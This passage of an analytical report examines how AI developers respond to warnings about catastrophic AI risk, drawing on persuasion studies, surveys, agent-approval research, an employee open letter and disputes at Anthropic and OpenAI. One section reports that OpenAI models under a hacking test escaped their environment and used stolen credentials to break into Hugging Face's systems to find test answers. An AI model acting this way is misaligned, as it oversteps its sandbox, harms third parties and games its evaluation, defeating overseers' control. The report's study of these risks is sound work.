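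The control argument was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It was the third worst at raising people's estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. People's opinions of an argument are therefore a poor guide to whether it persuaded them.

In an earlier round, the researchers had listed counterarguments below each argument. Of the 40 people in that comparison, 21 lowered their estimates, often after calling the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. Some readers may have given the counterarguments more weight than they deserved, or taken their mere existence as a sign that the danger was doubtful. Engineers usually hear the counterarguments too, from colleagues if not from the person giving the warning.

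An appeal to expert opinion did worst. The message was that experts gave substantial credence to human extinction, with 5 percent as an example. But people's estimates beforehand averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11 percent, so for many the experts' figure was reassuring. Similarly, a lab leader who puts the risk at 10 percent might alarm an engineer who thought it was 1 percent and calm one who thought it was 30 percent.

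### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about harms closer to people's lives. They expect people to avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly AI could improve and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Trippenbach, Scala and their colleagues work for organisations involved in campaigning and advocacy, including the Seismic Foundation, and aim to mobilise the public behind AI regulation.

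In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 AI risk messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method shows which messages people prefer but not whether any of them works. Suppose a woman has a 5 percent chance of signing a petition if she reads nothing, 10 percent if she reads about extinction and 12 percent if she reads about jobs. She might choose the jobs message every time, even though the extinction message would double her chance of signing. Trippenbach and colleagues' results can therefore be compatible with Roniger's, in which a fearful article about catastrophe increased support for regulation compared with no article.

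People may also misjudge what would move them to act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own risk of losing one with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A warning that feels personal can therefore lead people to a response, such as retraining, that doesn't address the wider problem.

It is also unclear whether the ranking applies to engineers. Trippenbach and colleagues say that people in AI safety were moved by early warnings of mortal danger, and suggest that such people are unusual. Many engineers may respond more like the public. But if a message about jobs persuades them, they might press for protection against unemployment and leave tests for dangerous models unchanged.

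### Interviews with researchers in 2022

In an early attempt to persuade AI researchers, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented two arguments, that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have a reason to stop people from switching them off, and then discussed the researcher's objections. Field drew the statements in the 2025 survey of experts from transcripts of these interviews.

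Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 51 percent (about 42 people) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent (about 12 people) said it had led them to do something new in their work. Even if the interview had no effect on those who didn't reply, it affected the beliefs of 43 percent of the original 97 and the work of 12 percent, by their own account.

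These figures are encouraging for a single conversation, but the study had no comparison group. Some researchers might have changed their views anyway as AI improved during those months. They were also reporting to the person who had interviewed them, so they may have overstated the conversation's effect. The question about beliefs did not cover the direction of the change, and a "new action" could be as small as reading a paper.

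Of the 55 interviewees who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they needed more knowledge, a more specific research question or some incentive. In the terms of Rogers's theory, they lacked self-efficacy or faced high response costs. Some of those who weren't interested thought that the problem was not theirs to solve or that their skills lay elsewhere. Many researchers assumed that companies, governments or society in general would deal with it. They saw no reason to act themselves, though they didn't deny the danger or think it was unsolvable.

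None of the people who later reported a new action had said during the interview that they were interested in alignment research. They may have made small changes within their existing projects, or become interested afterwards. Judging the interviews only by researchers' stated interest would have missed them.

These results are dated, because a researcher interviewed today would start with different beliefs about what AI can do and would probably have heard the main arguments already.

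### Readings for researchers

Gates and a colleague, Burns, also asked roughly 28 machine-learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Technical pieces by machine-learning authors did best, led by a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt. The more philosophical essays, which were popular among people already worried about AI, did worst. In their comments, researchers asked for empirical evidence and objected to speculation and an emphasis on fear.

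This pilot survey is also dated, and it measured approval rather than persuasion. Steinhardt's posts contain little about catastrophe, so a researcher could enjoy and agree with them without becoming more worried. Gates's own talk was among the readings that did well, and the participants probably knew Gates was running the survey. Researchers may also have trusted authors from their own field.

Field's survey tested persuasion directly by randomly assigning experts to read one of four short passages. They rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. One passage, from Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarised the fears about alignment. Another was an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

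The experts rated Russell's passage most favourably, but none of the passages changed their beliefs significantly, though there was a slight trend towards more concern. Only 87 of the 111 experts got past the reading, which leaves about 22 for each passage. Comparing two groups of that size on their answers after the reading has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about d = 0.85 or larger, nearly three times the average effect of a fear appeal. Using each expert's earlier answers as well makes the comparison more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect an effect of ordinary size. The result is compatible with both no effect and the modest effect that warnings usually have.

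Some experts also gave reasons for disliking what they had read. One objected specifically to the argument, saying that the passage extrapolated "naively" from a set of data points. Another complained that the United States was restricting AI while its enemies overtook it, which is an objection to a remedy and doesn't address whether the danger is real. A third dismissed a passage as "the usual dramatic narrativization" without any evidence. These comments could reflect defensiveness, reasoned disagreement or both.

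### An evening at Harvard

The clearest evidence that familiarity reduces persuasion comes from a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end.

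In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys, and their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The size of the change depended on how much respondents had previously heard or read about the arguments.

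| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before.

The "expert" row attracts attention but is weak evidence. The two people who moved both went down, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time if either direction were equally likely. The lack of upward movement is a little more informative. Among the other 79 people, 29 raised their estimates, or about 37 percent. If each expert had the same chance of doing so, the probability that none of the ten would is

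(1 − 0.37)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01.

But 22 percent of the people who had heard a great deal moved up, and if the experts resembled them, the probability is about 0.08. The experts may simply have continued the trend among well-read members of the audience.

The link between familiarity and resistance could be partly an artifact, because Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Even if participants had started with similar knowledge, those who had just learned a lot might have underrated what they knew before, and those who had heard nothing new might have overrated it. Both errors would make the link look stronger.

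The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Although the survey was anonymous, people may have felt some pressure to report more concern after the talk. An "expert" here was someone who knew the arguments about AI risk well, such as a safety researcher or a keen reader, and need not have built an AI system.

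### Why well-informed people move so little

People who hardly respond to a warning may be defending themselves against it, may already know the arguments or may already be so worried that they have little room to move. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, helps to show what each explanation predicts:

new odds = old odds × strength of the new evidence

A newcomer who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of catastrophe has odds of 1. If an argument multiplies those odds by 1.6, her estimate rises to about 62 percent, which is roughly the average change among those at Harvard who had heard only a little. An expert who took the same argument into account years ago should multiply his odds by 1 and stay at 50 percent. Someone who starts at 95 percent and finds the argument as strong as the newcomer does would rise only to 97 percent.

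A ceiling can therefore explain small changes only among people who started with high estimates. At Harvard, prior familiarity had no significant correlation with starting estimates, so a ceiling probably doesn't explain why familiar people moved less. Before the reading, Field's experts gave an average response of 3.13 on a scale from 1 to 5 to the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, so they had plenty of room to move on at least that statement. A ceiling is more plausible for the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, since 77 percent already agreed with it.

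Prior knowledge fits the Harvard results better, but it can't fully explain Field's, because many of Field's experts barely knew the arguments. They were given less than five minutes of reading and had nobody to answer their objections, whereas Gates talked with researchers for up to an hour. The interviews may have had more lasting effects on people new to AI safety, but Gates's evidence was too weak to be sure. A short warning may fail with newcomers who would respond to a conversation.

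People can also know an argument well and still reject it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, spent eight weeks reading, writing and arguing. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

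Yet the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants attributed their changes to something other than the project's arguments. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the worried group gave such reasoning more weight.

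Defensiveness doesn't explain the sceptics' resistance very convincingly, since most of them were professional-quality forecasters, not AI developers with a career to protect. Experts also resist changing their minds on subjects that don't frighten anyone. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that after scientists with opposing theories worked together, about 34 percent of participants said beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

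This doesn't rule out defensiveness among engineers, and Field suspects it played some part in the experts' resistance. But none of these studies varied what experts would lose by accepting the warning, so none tested for defensiveness directly. The Harvard pattern is what one would expect if experts had nothing to defend and learned nothing new.

The sceptics in the 2023 project said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. If they meant it, the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 should have worried them more than further theoretical argument would. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. An engineer who isn't persuaded by an essay about extinction might still take notice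 when a test shows her own model attempting to escape, or when a sceptical colleague starts to worry.

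## Surveys of what AI developers believe, fear and do

Researchers can use surveys to reach developers who would never attend a talk about extinction, and to ask what they do at work as well as what they believe. But the results depend on developers' own accounts and on who chooses to respond.

Kestin and Soares describe a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI, though saying so in a questionnaire takes little effort or courage. The two surveys can't show whether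 researchers have become more worried, because their questions were different.

### What Field's experts believed

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also emailed about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and members of the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that funded the survey. The published percentages for occupation fit a total of 86 people, of whom 57 were academics, 14 worked in industry and eight were safety researchers.

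The table shows how many experts agreed with five of Field's statements before the reading test, and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
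| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

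The 77 percent of experts in the first row, who agreed that researchers should be concerned, may not have been very worried. Since 43 percent agreed that the risks are overstated, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves some attention but gets too much. None of Field's nine statements covered whether researchers could do anything about the danger, so the answers don't separate fatalists from people ready to act.

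The experts who replied may also have been unusually interested in the subject. If only 40 percent of those who ignored the email thought that researchers should be concerned, the figure for everyone Field contacted would be about 44 percent.

Field then asked how well the experts knew certain concepts. About 58 percent had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. For instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all pursue certain sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown, the figure was 63 percent. Only 2 percent had at most heard of logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

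These figures exaggerate how little the experts knew. More than 40 percent also knew two specialised machine-learning concepts by name at most, so some of the unfamiliarity would be expected with any narrow term. And 51 percent agreed that advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, so at least 14 percent accepted that conclusion while knowing the usual argument for it by name at most.

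### Does learning about the danger cause concern?

Among experts who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Experts who knew instrumental convergence were less likely to think that future AIs will be just tools without goals of their own (29 percent, compared with 41 percent). Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

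Teaching developers about AI safety may make them more concerned. But the concern may instead come first and lead people to the research, or temperament may explain both the concern and the interest in the research. The more concerned experts in Field's survey knew slightly less about practical machine learning, and someone who enjoys abstract thought experiments may both study safety theory and find it convincing.

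Part of the correlation comes from how Field recruited people. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship, and they had presumably joined it because they were already concerned. The published averages allow a rough check of how much they matter. About 26 of the 111 experts knew scalable oversight fairly well, and 15 percent of 26 is four people. The safety researchers' average of 1.29 on the off-switch statement fits seven answers adding up to 9, so none of the seven can have agreed with it. If all seven were among the 26, the share who agreed among the remaining 19 was

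4 / (26 − 7) ≈ 21 percent.

The gap then shrinks from 26 percentage points to 20, and with so few people, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

Learning about AI safety may still make developers more concerned, even though Field's short readings had no clear effect. Researchers could test this better by offering an AI safety course to a random half of the developers who apply for it, then surveying both halves some months later.

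### Developers put risks to the product first

Developers' general beliefs about AI may have little to do with how they treat risks in the systems they build. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, which use tools and act with limited supervision. Each developer ranked five risks they had already rated as relevant to their own product, and explained the order.

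The developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's success. Fourteen mentioned the agent's performance, 13 user adoption, and 11 the consequences of breaking regulations. They paid less attention to harms further from the product, such as job losses.

They also described what kept them from reducing risks. Twenty-two cited the engineering work that safeguards require, which was the most common obstacle. Twelve said safeguards could make the agent less useful or accurate, and nine mentioned time pressure. These are response costs, which had little effect in the security surveys but had led some of the IBM developers to put off actual work.

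Fifteen developers said that a risk arose in a component built by another team or lay outside their responsibilities. One called himself "the tech guy" and left regulatory concerns to the organisation. Such statements resemble the denial of responsibility that Harrington found alongside computer misuse, but they can also accurately describe who is in charge. Another developer's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw, but the team that owned the tool did not consider the flaw a priority, so the developer's team could only look for a workaround.

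Some of the developers gave higher priority to risks that nobody yet knew how to fix. One, for instance, ranked leaks of confidential data high because the remedy was "not fully understood yet". This fits poorly with Witte's model, in which people who see no good remedy turn to controlling their fear. But these developers were probably not frightened, and solving technical problems is their job. A hard problem may attract engineers as long as it seems solvable and their employer wants it solved. It's less clear that they would react the same way to a problem that could kill everyone.

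Seventeen of the developers also worried, with good reason, that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because these were AI models that could make mistakes themselves.

Lee and colleagues recruited only people at one company who had already worked on reducing risks, so developers elsewhere may do less. The counts cover only what came up in conversation, so if 22 people mentioned engineering work, the other 13 might have agreed had anyone asked them.

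### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents often stop to ask permission before they run a command or read a file. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. About 64 percent often did this for at least one type. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent did.

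Developers who knew about the dangers were no more careful than the others. Of the 147 who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 103 (70 percent) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 20 of the 46 (43 percent) who reported knowing of none.

To compare two such groups, researchers often use an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't:

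odds among those who knew of an incident = 103 / 44 ≈ 2.34

odds among those who did not = 20 / 26 ≈ 0.77

odds ratio = 2.34 / 0.77 ≈ 3.0

The first group was about 1.6 times as likely to skip the review (70 / 43 ≈ 1.6), not three times as likely. When an outcome is common, the odds ratio is much further from 1 than the ratio of the percentages.

Developers who use agents heavily might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without looking. Wu and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the logarithm of the odds while holding the other factors constant:

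ln(odds) = a + b × awareness + terms for frequency of use, length of use and recruitment channel

The adjusted odds ratio, e^b, was 2.76 among the 183 developers with complete answers, with a 95 percent interval from 1.32 to 5.78. If 43 percent of a group skip the review, multiplying the odds of skipping it by 2.76 gives a share of about 68 percent, with an interval from 50 to 82 percent.

If heavy use were the whole explanation, the adjusted ratio should have been close to 1. But the adjustment was crude, because about half the developers used agents daily, and a daily user may ask for one small fix or keep several agents running until evening.

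Habituation, the fading of attention to repeated warnings, is harder to rule out because Wu and colleagues did not count how many approval requests each developer received. The invented figures below show how much this could matter. Half the developers receive many requests and half receive few, and within each half, knowing about incidents has no effect on how carefully developers review actions.

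| | Many requests | Few requests |
|---|---|---|
| Know of an incident | 90% | 55% |
| Often approve without close review | 80% | 40% |

When the two halves are combined, 65 percent of those who know of an incident skip the review, compared with 47 percent of those who don't. The odds ratio is about 2, well within the reported interval, even though knowing of an incident has no effect on whether someone skips the review.

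Wu and colleagues did not measure developers' overall workload either. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more inclined to approve code they did not fully understand (correlation 0.24), but this result does not cover actions such as running commands. Workload could explain the link with awareness only if busy developers also knew of more incidents, which is plausible if they work on larger projects.

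The causation could also run the other way, since developers who approve actions carelessly are more likely to have an incident to report. Others may approve requests quickly because they prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it when it goes wrong, as 57 percent of the sample said they did. It is also reasonable to approve a harmless command without much thought, but that explanation is less reassuring for the 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They skipped close review more often than the rest for six of the seven types of action.

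The survey shows that a company can't assume developers who know about incidents are more careful than others, though it doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes developers careless. Developers who worried more were more likely to have certain habits, such as removing sensitive details before writing a prompt, but they were not more likely to use safeguards on the agent. Developers who inspected code changes line by line also reviewed several risky types of action more closely, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

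Both studies of agents examine everyday risks rather than catastrophic ones. A leaked password or a deleted database can seriously damage a company, but such accidents have happened before and their victims can usually recover. The studies therefore don't show how developers would respond to a catastrophic risk. Developers who click past a routine request might stop at once if they thought lives depended on it, or they might give a remote catastrophe even less thought than a leaked password.

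### The reasons people give for doubt

Some developers do little because they don't believe catastrophe is likely, and many people who share that view can give reasons for it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models sorted the premises by type, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction to find "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

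| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the rest. Given how many claims of each kind their arguments contained, the two sides disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as expected, and about current facts only half as often as expected.

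Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they give very different probabilities of catastrophe. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. If hostile AI systems try to manipulate people, he expects personal AI assistants to block them, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that there is no second chance after extinction. He compares permanently controlling a superintelligent system to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

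Other optimists on the podcast saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, or argued that AI, because people design it, lacks the drives evolution gave animals. None of these positions depends on being too frightened to look at the danger. Evidence could also show some of them to be wrong, for example if AI's abilities began to improve too quickly for developers to test each new system.

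However, knowing where people disagree doesn't reveal why they disagree. A developer who wants to keep building powerful AI is unlikely to say that extinction would be acceptable. If he is fooling himself, he is probably doing it through a forecast or a causal belief, such as that failures will always be recoverable. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argued as they did. Podcast guests are also practised at defending their opinions in public, and a typical developer may have much vaguer reasons.

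### Are sceptical developers defensive or unpersuaded?

Critics who are defending themselves are likely to avoid the argument, keep their conclusions when the evidence changes, and reject the danger more firmly when they have more to lose. The surveys offer a little evidence on each point.

LeCun engages with the argument by naming the step he thinks fails. Some of Field's respondents did the same. One wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives", which is a specific claim that others can dispute. But these were selected replies to optional questions, so they can't show how many sceptics have a worked-out objection.

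Researchers would have to question the same people more than once to see whether sceptics respond to evidence. The respondent quoted above also called language models "non-agential", at a time when fewer developers used agents. Wu and colleagues cite Stack Overflow surveys in which the share of developers using AI agents rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 59 percent in April 2026. Nobody knows whether the respondent has reconsidered, but agents that run commands for hours give him or her a reason to, even though they don't prove that AI has goals of its own.

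Respondents can be compared only roughly by how much they stand to lose. Industry professionals have more to lose from a slowdown than academics, and they agreed slightly more that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27). With only 14 people in the industry group, the interval around that difference runs from about −0.4 to 1.0. A survey would need about 250 people in each group to detect a difference of this size reliably. Industry professionals sounded less defensive than academics on two other statements. They were less confident that people can always turn an AI off, and they objected more strongly to the idea that safety work wastes time.

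The experts' hopes for AGI matched their beliefs about its dangers. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it. People who long for AGI may persuade themselves that it is controllable. But people who already think it is controllable also have less reason to fear it, and would reasonably want it sooner. Both explanations predict the same answers, so surveying more people would not help to decide between them.

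On this evidence, it would be unfair to say that sceptical developers in general are in denial, though some may be. Much of the gap between concern and practice has other causes. The IBM developers acknowledged the risks in their products but described deadlines, extra work and teams they could not direct as obstacles.

### Surveys of AI company staff

People can also believe a danger is real and keep quiet about it. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by the marketing firm Movchan Agency in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had at some point stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40 percent said they feared losing shares in their company.

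The question behind the headline figure covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so an employee who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count alongside one who feared a catastrophe. A marketing firm also benefits from a striking number. The reasons for silence are still informative, because people who notice a problem and fear for their careers have not denied that it exists.

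In the same survey, 72 percent said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capability. Since 82 percent had kept some concern to themselves, at least 54 percent must belong to both groups. In the earlier example of a letter that needs 60 of 100 engineers to sign, the letter could fail even though 72 of them wanted it, if enough of those 72 took their colleagues' silence for opposition and withheld their own names.

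A more careful survey may show how common this is. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for employee protections in AI, designed an anonymous questionnaire with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers the concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate such concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report.

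Employees with a grievance may be the most likely to answer a questionnaire from a group like AIWI. Anonymity should make the answers franker but makes respondents harder to verify, so AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Because AIWI does not record respondents' identities, nobody will be able to check whether those who report a concern later raise it at work.

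## What employees of AI companies have done

Employees risk little by answering an anonymous questionnaire, so their answers are worth comparing with what they do in public. During 2026 more than a thousand of them signed a joint statement about the pace of AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned, two senior colleagues agreed with him and stayed, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The individual cases show what a few worried people did, but not how typical those people are.

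### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They also wrote that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

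A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list saved that day contains 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the list had grown to 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

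A week earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI had been testing two models' hacking skills in a closed environment. The models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet through it and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training.

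The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. A signature is therefore a poor measure of how worried someone is.

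The statement's mild wording was partly meant to attract more signatures. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that it played down the danger. He wanted it to mention an option to "stop" before automated research got out of control. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi preferred Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have lost it many signatures.

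The request also left the companies free to carry on. Nolan reports that on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This was consistent with the statement, which committed its signatories to little.

### How much signing required

Signing was about as easy as a public protective action can be. It took a few minutes and only had to be done once, and fear appeals have had larger average effects on one-time actions than on repeated ones. Each signatory shared the exposure with more than a thousand others, and those at Anthropic and OpenAI had their employer's approval.

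Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or 24 percent, withheld their names. They may have feared for their careers or wanted to avoid attention from strangers online. Anonymous signatures raise the total, but a hesitant engineer can't learn from them whether anyone on her team has signed.

Most employees did not sign at all. thezvi quotes a count by Andrew Trask from the evening of 28 July:

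| Company | Share of employees who signed | Number of employees | Number who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The employee numbers come from LinkedIn and presumably include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, so the shares of engineers who signed were probably higher. Employees who did not sign were not necessarily opposed, since some may not have heard of the statement before it appeared.

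The Meta signatories had less support from their leadership. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reports. An engineer at Meta who signed was siding with the chief scientist against the chief executive. Her signature is better evidence of conviction than one from Anthropic, where the chief executive also signed.

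Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected to the joint statement, saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." The objection is fair when applied to a chief executive, who can delay a training run, but weaker when applied to a staff engineer, for whom a joint statement may be one of the few ways to influence the entire industry.

### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon resigned six weeks later, alone and without his employer's approval, and gave up shares to do it. He left the AI industry altogether, according to The Next Web, so he can't easily undo the decision.

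Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. But he worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. So the dispute is largely about whether the company will keep to that policy under pressure, which outsiders can't settle by looking for past violations.

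That helps to explain why his post contained so few specifics. Forlini criticised the lack of detail but also saw a possible benefit, since other researchers might find it easier to speak up if they didn't feel they had to prove wrongdoing.

Like Hubinger, Samuel Marks agreed with Coxon publicly and stayed at Anthropic, where he leads another safety team. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. He said they continue because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing less responsible developers. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that he stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely.

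The difference between Coxon's choices and those of Hubinger and Marks may reflect their jobs rather than their fear or courage. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities, so doing his job well meant making the models more powerful. Hubinger and Marks are paid to make them safer, so protective action is part of their ordinary work and earns them the respect of colleagues. Coxon could have taken such action at Anthropic only by changing roles or slowing his own team down, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether he tried.

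Marks also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If so, that counts against a simple theory of defensive denial, since senior people usually own more shares and have more invested in the work. They may know more about unreleased models, or feel secure enough to admit their fears. At Anthropic, many of them may also have joined early because they were already worried. This is one employee's impression, though, and no published survey confirms it.

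Some critics suspect that such warnings are advertising. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the charge that AI companies exaggerate their products' power to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. The charge is plausible for vague claims that AI will be immensely powerful, but less so for Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which could worry investors just before a public share sale.

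### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few further details.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive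 details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly in another context. Hubinger published an opinion about risk, whereas OpenAI accused its researchers of mishandling information, so the two cases do not show that Anthropic tolerates criticism and OpenAI punishes it.

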